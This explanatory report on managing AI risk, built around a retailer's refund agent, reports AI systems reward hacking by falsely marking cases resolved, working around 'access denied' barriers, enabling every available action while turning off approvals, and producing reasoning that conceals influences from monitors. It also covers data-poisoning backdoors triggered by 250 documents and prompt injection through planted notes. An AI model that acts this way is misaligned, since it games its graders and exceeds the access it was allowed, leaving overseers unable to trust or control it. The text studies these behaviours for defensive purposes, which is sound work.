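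For a frontier developer, the main risk indicator is usually a score on a test of dangerous capability. The control indicators might measure how well the developer protects the model from theft, or how often users get past its refusals. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must reach a stated level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

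They admit in a footnote that nobody can yet establish such links with much confidence. The retailer's task is easier because its tests directly measure the harm, a wrong refund. Cybench measures solved exercises, and for that ability to lead to $500 million in damage, someone has to want to attack, get access to the model and find a victim with poor defences. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticise the capability thresholds that developers use in practice for often leaving out these outside conditions.

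### Who sets the limit, and against what

In older industries, a regulator usually sets the risk tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. The UK nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death per plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. In safety engineering generally, operators must reduce risks between two such limits as far as is reasonably practicable.

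Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should also set the tolerance for advanced AI through a democratic process, and that developers should publish their own until then. Where severity is hard to put in money, they suggest describing a scenario and attaching a probability to it. A developer might accept at most a 10% chance a year that its model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. (Such a limit seems alarmingly loose, but at least the public could object to it.)

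The refund agent raises the same question of who should decide how much risk to accept. The retailer can reasonably choose how much of its own money to risk on wrong refunds. But wrongful refusals and leaked addresses hurt its customers, who have no say in the decision, so a limit based only on the retailer's profits would allow too much risk to them.

Many AI developers avoid a fixed limit by estimating marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which every comparison looks acceptable while total risk keeps rising. If the retailer allows each new version of its agent to make 10% more errors than the last, the error rate will be about 2.6 times the original after ten updates. A fixed tolerance of one wrong refund a day would stop this increase early on.

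The tolerance also needs a safety margin. The European code requires a margin that covers improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that don't reveal its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit this margin. For the retailer, the margin could simply allow for holiday traffic. If traffic doubles in December, an error rate that produced one wrong refund a day in October will produce two.

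### Harms too rare to count

Analysts can estimate the risk of wrong refunds by counting failures, because wrong refunds are common enough to show up in tests. They need other methods for harms that might happen once in ten million requests, or for a large cyberattack that has never happened. They can extrapolate from tests, model how the harm would come about, or ask experts, and they often have to combine these methods.

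*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes how to get more information from a test that finds no failures. Because a model's answers vary, a prompt that it refuses once may still have a one in a thousand chance of producing a dangerous answer the next time. The researchers estimate this chance, *p*, for every test prompt, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words or by repeating the prompt many times and counting the dangerous answers.

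They then take the ten prompts with the highest chances and convert each chance, *p*, into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score should rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They can extend this line to forecast the chance for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the sizes and models they tried, this fell to 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is still more precise than anything a team could infer from a clean test run alone.

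The same work shows how small chances add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. A company could therefore find no prompt that reliably gets a harmful answer and still expect its model to give one in use.

The method assumes that test prompts come from the same population as real ones, but attackers change their prompts until something works. Jones and colleagues tested it only on sets up to a thousand times larger than the original. Extrapolating from the refund agent's 3,000 tests to 3.65 million requests a year would go slightly beyond that range. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and used its 2024 models, so a test by outsiders on newer systems would be useful.

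### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

When no test can produce the harm, analysts describe how it might happen and estimate how likely each step is. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which follow the possible consequences of an initial fault, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes.

The retailer could use a simple version for a mass leak of customer records. Suppose it expects 20 serious attacks a year, and 5% of them get the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. In 10% of those cases, the limits on the agent's access also fail, and in half of those, the attacker copies the records before anybody notices. Multiplying these gives 0.05 leaks a year, or one every 20 years. If a leak costs $2 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year.

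Analysts have to estimate each probability given that the earlier steps have already happened. The access limits may fail in 10% of ordinary attacks, but an attacker skilled enough to control the agent may get past them half the time. The estimate then rises to one leak every four years. Analysts who multiply the ordinary failure rates of their safeguards can greatly underestimate the risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack causes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a similar, established method called FAIR, which companies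 use to express cyber risk as a yearly financial loss.

Their example of ransomware against small businesses starts with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. It assumes 10 criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year. About 6.4% of attacks succeed, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the chances of getting in, taking control, moving through the network and so on. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the total is about $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers worked out what each gang member would earn and found it plausible, if "unexceptional" for a security professional in the West.

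Nine of the 43 security experts invited then estimated how an AI system that could complete particular hacking exercises would change each input. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. After comparing their reasons in a workshop, they estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts correct one another without having to agree. A computer then drew random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a range of total losses.

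The experts covered only the small-business scenario, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five security experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected losses. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, losses appeared to fall. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder attackers and gave ranges that were too narrow. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces losses in those scenarios.

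Where both groups made estimates, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans' but much lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total losses could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Even the simulated experts gave wide ranges. For AI-assisted ransomware attacks on small businesses, they estimated 4 to 58 criminal groups, an 18% to 93% chance of getting into a network, and a recovery cost of $0.28 million to $1.8 million. The product of the three high values is about 480 times the product of the three low ones, although the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

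Much of this uncertainty comes from poor data. Criminals don't publish their failed attacks, victims often keep quiet, and the researchers found estimates of the average ransom that differed about fourfold. The models also leave out improvements in defence. They handle rare, enormous losses badly because experts struggle to judge such losses intuitively. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They think the comparisons between risks are more useful, such as when deciding which attacks to defend against first.

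### The charge of false precision

It is reasonable to question the value of a figure like $102 million when its authors advise against relying on it. The number looks like a measurement but depends on several judgements, and people tend to forget the range around it once it appears on a slide. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to divide up a budget. A team under pressure to launch can also adjust a few uncertain inputs until the total falls below the limit.

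The usual reply is that developers who refuse to state a number are still deciding how much risk to accept. Campos and colleagues point out that developers already set a tolerance through the safeguards they choose, but outsiders can't tell what it is. The retailer that launches after 3,000 clean tests, with no other safeguard, has accepted a possible loss of $438,000 a year, even if nobody calculated it. Writing down the figure gives the finance director a chance to reject that risk.

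Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may have estimates that differ a hundredfold. If they fill in the same model, they can see that they agree about the damage but disagree about the number of attackers, then look for evidence on that point. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that a numerical threshold lets people see when they are approaching it. The paper proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues used the same technique.

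The reply is convincing about tolerances but much less so about estimates. An organisation can set a precise tolerance even when its estimate of the risk is rough. It should set the tolerance before seeing the estimate, then compare it with the high end of the estimated range. If the tolerance is $500 million a year and the estimated yearly loss is between $10 million and $5 billion, the developer has not shown that the risk is acceptable, even if the middle of the range is below $500 million. The developer can add safeguards, collect better evidence or wait.

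### What analysts cannot yet do

Some harms fit this approach badly. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and other human rights violations as examples that are hard to express even as rough scores. There is no relevant history for estimating the risk of losing control over an AI system, and it is even more disputed whether anyone can give human extinction a meaningful probability. An organisation may do better with a flat rule in such cases. The retailer can forbid its agent from using a customer's ethnicity to judge a claim without putting a monetary value on the harm of discrimination.

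Analysts also lack a settled method for combining different kinds of evidence into one risk model, or for capturing how one risk affects another, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A developer may have capability scores, records of how customers use its AI model, incident reports, and experiments that measure how much the model helps people do something harmful. Each describes a different part of the path to harm.

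Adding up separate risks is just as difficult. In their safety frameworks, most developers assess each risk separately and don't explain how to decide whether the total is acceptable. One traditional method is to weight each risk and add them together. Another is to accept an increase in one risk if the organisation has reduced others by at least as much. Both methods require a common scale, and it is hard to say how many prevented frauds would make up for one biological attack.

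The refund agent has a small version of this problem. A new model might halve the number of wrong refunds and double the number of leaked addresses. If the retailer measured both harms only in dollars, it could easily call this an improvement, because it pays for the refunds and its customers suffer most of the harm from the leaks. Separate limits for money, wrongful refusals and privacy would prevent that trade, although the retailer would still have to decide how strict each limit should be.

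## Controlling risk in training data and reward signals

If the refund agent makes more mistakes than the retailer will tolerate, the retailer could fine-tune the model on 40,000 old customer-service chats to teach it how experienced staff handle claims. Those chats also contain card numbers, decisions based on an old returns policy, and anything else customers typed. Frontier developers have the same problem with hundreds of millions of documents, mostly from the web.

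It is better to deal with bad data before training, because deleting a document afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The surest remedy is to train again without the document, which can cost as much as the original run.

### Recording sources and reviewing changes

A provenance record states where each batch of data came from, who collected it and when, what permission covers its use and what anyone has done to it since. The retailer's record might state that the returns desk exported the chats on July 3 and that version 4 of a script removed the card numbers. A developer that trains on web pages should record each page's address and download date, because pages change.

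The record takes little effort if staff make it as they collect the data, but reconstructing it a year later is slow and sometimes impossible. Teams usually discover a gap when they need to find specific data. For example, a customer may want her chats removed, or a website's owner may report that an intruder altered its pages in May. Without a record, the team has to throw away far more data than necessary or keep data it should remove.

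Data also changes after collection. RAND recommends that organisations document and review every change to training datasets, model code and configurations, partly to protect against poisoning. Review can also catch honest mistakes. If an engineer at the retailer deleted all chats longer than 5,000 words to save money, the deleted chats would mostly be difficult disputes, and the agent would never learn to handle them. A colleague who had to approve the change might notice this problem.

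Review delays each change by a few hours. To make sure that nobody skips it, the team can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved files and compare it with the fingerprint of the files that go into training. A mismatch shows that somebody changed the data after approval, but the check can't detect bad data that reviewers approved.

### Removing illegal and private material

Some material, such as sexual images of children, should never be used in training. A program can compare each file's fingerprint with those of known illegal images, but it will miss new ones. Developers also need classifiers, which are models that sort material into categories, and staff who can handle what the classifiers flag.

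Private information is harder to define. A program can easily find a 16-digit card number, but it may miss a customer's mention of her neighbour's operation, which is private but expressed in ordinary words. Strict rules also damage good data. If the retailer's order numbers also have 16 digits, a script that deletes every 16-digit number will leave the agent with no examples of how to look up an order. It is better to replace each real card number with an invented one.

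The worst sign that the cleaning has failed is a model that repeats a real customer's details to a stranger. The retailer can catch the problem earlier by planting 500 invented card numbers in the raw chats and counting how many remain after cleaning. If 10 remain, the script misses about 2%, and a dataset that started with 6,000 real card numbers probably still holds about 120. The estimate is reliable only if the planted numbers look like real ones, including those that customers type with spaces or split over two messages.

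### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Some text, such as research on what makes a virus spread more easily, can be dangerous to train on even if it is legal and accurate. Developers can teach a model to refuse questions about such research, but the knowledge remains in the weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether removing the text before pretraining works better.

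The filter has two stages. First, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses), and a simple program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage, which took very little computation. A small classifier then checked whether each flagged document was really about the dangerous topics. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training a model.

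The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text). In the main phase, the filtered models were trained on none of the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the total. These models did as well on tests of unrelated knowledge as a model trained on the unfiltered data. On questions about dual-use biology, they scored at chance level when they had to judge each answer separately. The researchers had to repair the biology test first, because a model could score 46% by picking the longest of the four answers.

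The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps of such an attack. The filtered models substantially resisted it for 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

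Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which an attacker would not find expensive. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the larger obstacle, since the biology dataset and its companion tests cost their makers over $200,000. They admit that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

Filtering training data limits only what a model can answer from memory. The filtered models still answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so an agent that can search the web may look up what it never learned. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied a passage.

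Filtering training data also seems to work for removing factual knowledge but not for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and resist it, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents that a filter can remove. This explanation is plausible but untested. Their models were small and had no training as chatbots, and the tests were multiple-choice.

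The larger drawback of filtering is lost data. In the last phase of training, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the list and the classifier together removed 4.96%, so the classifier would have kept nearly half of what the list flagged. Overly strict filtering may also be harder to notice than overly loose filtering, which shows up when the model answers questions it should not be able to answer. The only sign that a filter is too strict may be that a medical student gets a poor explanation of an ordinary virus, which few standard tests would catch.

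Outsiders have trouble judging whether a company has filtered its training data well. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none explained precisely what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result.

### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that give a model a hidden or harmful behaviour. A filter for dangerous topics can miss these examples because it looks for text that is openly about those topics, and the examples may look like harmless junk. Often the aim is a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

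Researchers used to describe the threat of data poisoning in terms of the percentage of training data an attacker controlled. One earlier experiment assumed 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, and that number grows with the dataset, so large developers had some reason to feel safe.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged that assumption. They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They poisoned each dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure without further training.

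The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The measure of success was how much more unpredictable each model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 is noticeable on this scale, and the successful attacks produced increases above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The larger models' extra clean text did not prevent the attack, even though it reduced the planted share of the training data from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

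Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, so the retailer can't protect its agent by adding more good chats to the bad ones. The backdoored models also mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who guesses nearly right will probably see normal behaviour.

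These results undermine the idea that a large dataset is a defence in itself, but they do not show that 250 documents would compromise a released product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and earlier studies of that question are inconclusive. More training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. Both behaviours planted in the pretraining tests were simple, and producing an agent that secretly steals data may take more examples.

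### Why random samples miss the poison

Many teams check a dataset by reading a random sample. Suppose 250 of a developer's 100 million documents are poisoned, and its staff read 100,000 chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%.

At a minute per document, the staff would read for about 1,670 hours and have only a 22% chance of seeing a poisoned document. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 1.19 million documents, which is roughly ten years' work for one person. If a reader recognises a poisoned document only half the time, the 22% chance of finding one falls to about 12%. It falls by the same amount if the dataset doubles and the attacker still needs only 250 documents.

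A provenance record can make the search much smaller. Suppose it shows that 20,000 of the documents came from websites registered in the month before the download. If the 250 poisoned documents are among them, a random sample of 240 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Once staff find one, they can remove everything from the same source.

This works only if the suspicion is right, and an attacker may prefer a respected site. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. A developer should compare copies of a page from different dates, because the older copy may not contain a planted passage.

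Programs can also search every document for warning signs, such as an unusual string that appears in hundreds of otherwise unrelated texts. Suppose such a search flags 90% of the poisoned documents, or 225, and 0.1% of the clean ones, or about 100,000. That is too many to read, but the developer can delete them all and lose only 0.1% of its data. The 25 poisoned documents that remain are far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments.

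An attacker who expects the search could plant more documents or disguise them better. Souly and colleagues also mention a method for teaching a model a response that never appears in the training data, so developers need to test the finished model too. But the defender has an advantage because the attacker has to choose the documents first. A developer that keeps a copy of an old dataset can search it again whenever somebody discovers a new kind of attack.

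A team may not find out that its poisoning checks have failed until someone uses the backdoor trigger. It can test the checks earlier by having a colleague hide 250 harmless, secretly marked documents in the raw data and count how many get through. The colleague should keep a list of the documents so that the team can remove any the checks missed before training starts.

This is a reason to spend money and attention on provenance checks and targeted searches before random reading. Random samples are still useful for finding common faults. If 2% of the retailer's chats follow the old returns policy, a random sample of 150 chats has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

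### Keeping test questions out

A model trained on the answers to a test will get an inflated score. The retailer could cause this by accident if it draws its training chats and test requests from the same archive.

Suppose the agent orders the wrong refund on 0.5% of new requests, but half of the test requests were in its training data and it gets all of those right. The measured error rate is then 0.25%, which implies 25 wrong orders a day at 10,000 daily requests. The retailer tolerates one wrong refund a day, so it asks for a checking program that catches 96% of wrong orders. But the agent actually makes 50 wrong orders a day, so two get past the program, which is double the tolerance.

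The easiest way to keep test requests out of the training data is to set them aside before anyone prepares that data. The team can then search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This search is easy but misses paraphrases and translations. Public tests are harder to protect because people copy the questions onto other websites. A model that does much better on an old test than on new questions of the same difficulty was probably trained on the old ones, so somebody has to keep writing new questions and keep them private.

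### How a faulty grader teaches cheating

In reinforcement learning, a grader assigns the reward, so a mistake in the grader affects the model much as a bad training document does. RAND's advice on recording and reviewing changes should therefore also apply to the grader's code.

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes two kinds of grader. A reward model is trained on people's judgements of good and bad answers, and those judgements can go out of date when the company changes its policy. A rule-based grader checks an answer against simple statements, such as "the refusal should contain a brief apology". Staff can update rules more easily, but an answer may satisfy every rule and still be useless to the customer.

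Suppose the retailer trains its agent on difficult disputes, and the grader gives one point whenever a case is marked "resolved". The agent honestly resolves 5% of these disputes. In 1% of its attempts, it engages in reward hacking by marking the case as resolved without doing anything for the customer.

Of 1,000 attempts, 10 are false entries, which all earn the point, and 990 are honest, of which about 50 earn it. Hacks are 1% of the attempts but 17% of the rewarded ones. If each round of training made the agent copy the previous round's rewarded attempts in proportion, the share of hacks would rise from 1% to 17%, then to 80% and 99%. Real training moves in smaller steps, and the agent's honest work may improve during it, but the hack will keep spreading as long as it earns the point more often than honest work does.

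Catching only some of the hacks isn't enough. If the grader spots half of the false entries and gives them zero, the share of false entries still reaches about 91% after three rounds. An honest attempt earns 0.05 points on average, so the grader would have to catch more than 95% of false entries before honest attempts scored higher on average.

A penalty changes this calculation. If the agent loses a point for each false entry the grader catches, the grader needs to catch only about 48% of them to make honest work the better choice. But the penalty applies only to cheating the grader can detect. If the grader always misses one kind, training will remove the other kinds and leave that one. After each round, the retailer should therefore have people read a selection of the highest-scoring chats, where cheating is most likely to be, and call some of those customers.

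### When bad habits spread

A faulty grader may cause damage beyond the task it grades. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* explains that problematic behaviour a model learns in one field can spread to others. An agent that earns points for false case records might also become less honest about delivery dates, even though its grader for that task worked correctly.

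OpenAI's researchers tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They mixed a small share of realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction into a model's normal reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered behaviours such as deception, flattery and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health. Later harmful fine-tuning had less effect on the model, which still followed helpful instructions as readily as before.

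This is encouraging for developers who can't find every fault in their graders, but the evidence comes from the company that developed the method. The Decoder also notes that there is no direct comparison with Anthropic's approach, which trains models on a written statement of values.

A model can also score well on such tests because it has learned what graders like. A July 2026 paper listed in *All Science Papers* by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the reinforcement learning developers use in production makes models seek reward more. A fall in visible misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model has become more honest or that it has become better at guessing what earns points, and we cannot tell which from the 44 improved scores.

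### OpenAI's rules for datasets and graders

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning, as part of a plan to require structured safety documents before such training continues. Under these guidelines, The Indian Express reports, developers should use AI agents to clean training datasets, then add manual review and quality checks. They should also avoid rewarding hacks and tune graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment.

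Cleaning the tasks matters as much as fixing the grader. If a dispute in the retailer's training set has no honest solution, perhaps because the order number is missing, every rewarded attempt is a hack, so even rare hacks will dominate what the agent learns from that task. Removing the broken task is easier than building a grader that catches every way of faking the result.

The guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

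The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the analysis of earlier training runs among OpenAI's proposals. This is an easy way to find which tasks rewarded exploits, so that the developer can repair them before the next run. thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but wants a model's attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if something stops it. This is sensible for graders, because a slightly different version of an exploit that earned no points might have worked.

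Controlling these risks takes time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and that the new requirements slow releases. This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the data or the graders.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is due to have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to relevant training data and records of changes to training. One of the claims it will examine is that training did not reward models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published report, but cannot do so just because a finding is unfavourable.

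## Choosing an architecture that can be checked and contained

A model trained on clean data with a careful grader will still make mistakes. Architecture largely determines whether anybody notices them and how much damage they do. The model's architecture is how it computes an answer, including whether it writes out its reasoning. The system's architecture consists of the tools the model can use, the text it receives, the programs that check its output and the people who approve its actions.

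The retailer buys its model, so it designs only the surrounding system. The developer has already decided how the model reasons and who can have a copy.

| Decision | What it settles | Changing it later |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model reasons in readable text | How much a reviewer can learn about why it acted | The developer may have to train a new model |
| Whether the developer publishes the weights | Who can correct, restrict or withdraw the model | Nobody can recall the copies |
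| What the agent can reach | The most damage one mistake can do | Engineers rework every task that relied on the wider access |
| Whether outside text can change the agent's plan | How much a planted instruction can achieve | Engineers rewrite the agent |
| Which actions need approval | Which mistakes a person can stop | The retailer changes its payment system and its staffing |

RAND lists access control and network separation among the controls for the design phase. Adding them late is disruptive. In 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, and required its strictest security for all work with them. OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads then stayed paused until staff could move them to environments that met the new standard.

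### Reasoning that people can read

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the refund agent rejects a claim and its chain of thought mentions a 14-day limit, a supervisor can see that the agent applied the old returns policy, rather than seeing only the refusal.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why hard problems tend to leave a trace in a model's chain of thought. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, networks that pass information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can't go straight back to an early one, so the model has to write it down as text, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. When a task takes more consecutive steps than the stack allows, the model therefore has to do some of the working in its chain of thought.

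Nothing guarantees that people can understand a model's chain of thought, but models learn from human writing and mostly use words in their ordinary sense. A model can do easy tasks without writing anything down, so Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought on such tasks is not strong evidence of safety. Reviewers can use it to find faults but not to rule them out.

Some newer designs let a model do more computation before it writes each word. In a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times. If a model has 60 layers and 20 of them run four times, information passes through 120 layers of calculation between one word and the next, and the extra 60 leave no text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones in studies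 while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning also makes a model harder for competitors to copy.

OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than that other companies might copy the method and take it further.

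OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most detailed measurements of this loss. Astra performed a task, and a second model then answered a question about it, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw the chain of thought, the actions or both. At most lengths of reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it saw only the chain of thought and also when it saw both, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in use. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions, though OpenAI attributes some of that gain to quirks in the tests.

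Most of the loss came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes almost none. When its reasoning was as long as Sol's, much, but not all, of the gap closed. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of about 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. But OpenAI identified that misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so a model whose reasoning reveals less could receive fewer flags without behaving better. Results also improved on tests that measure outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, and these tests are better evidence here.

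It is unclear how much of the loss comes from the looped design. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain why Astra can control the form of its written reasoning more than earlier models could, but this does not rule out other effects of architecture on how easily people can monitor it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. So does lower perplexity, which means the base model predicts text better. An ordinary transformer would therefore also become harder to monitor as it improved, though perhaps more slowly. In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026), Pachocki calls for developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, until monitoring catches up. He has not said what the first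 limit should be.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra round of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Monitoring improved in all three models they tried it on, but these were test models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less useful to a monitor, for example by training that compressed it. The method also needs written reasoning, so it would probably do little for a model that does nearly all its thinking internally.

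The choice of architecture is therefore worth recording before training begins. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer who chooses a less readable design should report the decision in the system card, the safety document published with a model. If readability falls during training, the developer could go back to an earlier version. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an inexpensive way to track this, with a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate how legible and complete the reasoning is. The retailer can't run such checks during training, but it can ask competing suppliers for their results.

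### Publishing the weights

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can correct a fault for every customer at once, or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy that the developer can't correct or switch off. Suppose people download a model 50,000 times before a researcher finds that it gives usable help with a dangerous chemical. If the developer publishes a corrected version and 90% of users switch to it, 5,000 copies remain unchanged, probably including the copy of anyone who wanted that help.

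Publishing a model's weights also removes the safeguards that run outside them, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a short round of fine-tuning can usually remove the model's refusals. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore test the model with its refusals trained away and allow for better tools that others may later build around it.

Published weights have advantages. Outside researchers can examine the model's internal workings and try attacks that need direct access to it. A hospital can use the model without sending patient records to a supplier. The retailer could keep the exact version it tested, whereas a supplier may replace or retire a hosted model.

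For a model whose worst misuse is minor, these benefits may well justify publishing the weights. For a more dangerous model, it makes sense to start with hosting, since the developer can still publish the weights later but can't withdraw them after publication.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. At the start of each chat, the refund agent could receive a temporary key that opens only the logged-in customer's orders and expires when the chat ends. Somebody who tricks the agent would then expose only that customer's orders. A single password that opens every customer's orders would be easy to set up, but the same trick would expose perhaps two million customers.

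The payment system should enforce its limits in the same way. It can reject any refund above $200, whatever the agent sends. An instruction to respect these limits is weaker because it works only when the agent follows it. OpenAI tested how its models respond to barriers such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. The stakes were mostly low and OpenAI had switched off its outer safeguards, but a 19% rate is still far too high for a limit on payments.

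Agents can also grant too much access themselves. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra enabled every available action across the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. The retailer can prevent this by blocking its agent from changing permissions, including its own.

### Separating instructions from content

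The false supervisor's note in the photo of a broken lamp was an example of prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that the agent treats as an instruction. Least privilege limits the damage but doesn't stop the agent from following the note.

Newer models resist these attacks better. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Sol withstood 96.23% of planted instructions, and the newer Astra withstood 99.79%. If each attempt had the same independent 0.21% chance of working against Astra, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success, and a program could send those in an afternoon. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 selected attacks with 15 attempts allowed per scenario, and estimated a success rate of 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

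CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduces reliance on the model's resistance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model turns the trusted instructions into a short program that sets out what the agent will do. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and returns information that the program can use but that can't change the program's steps.

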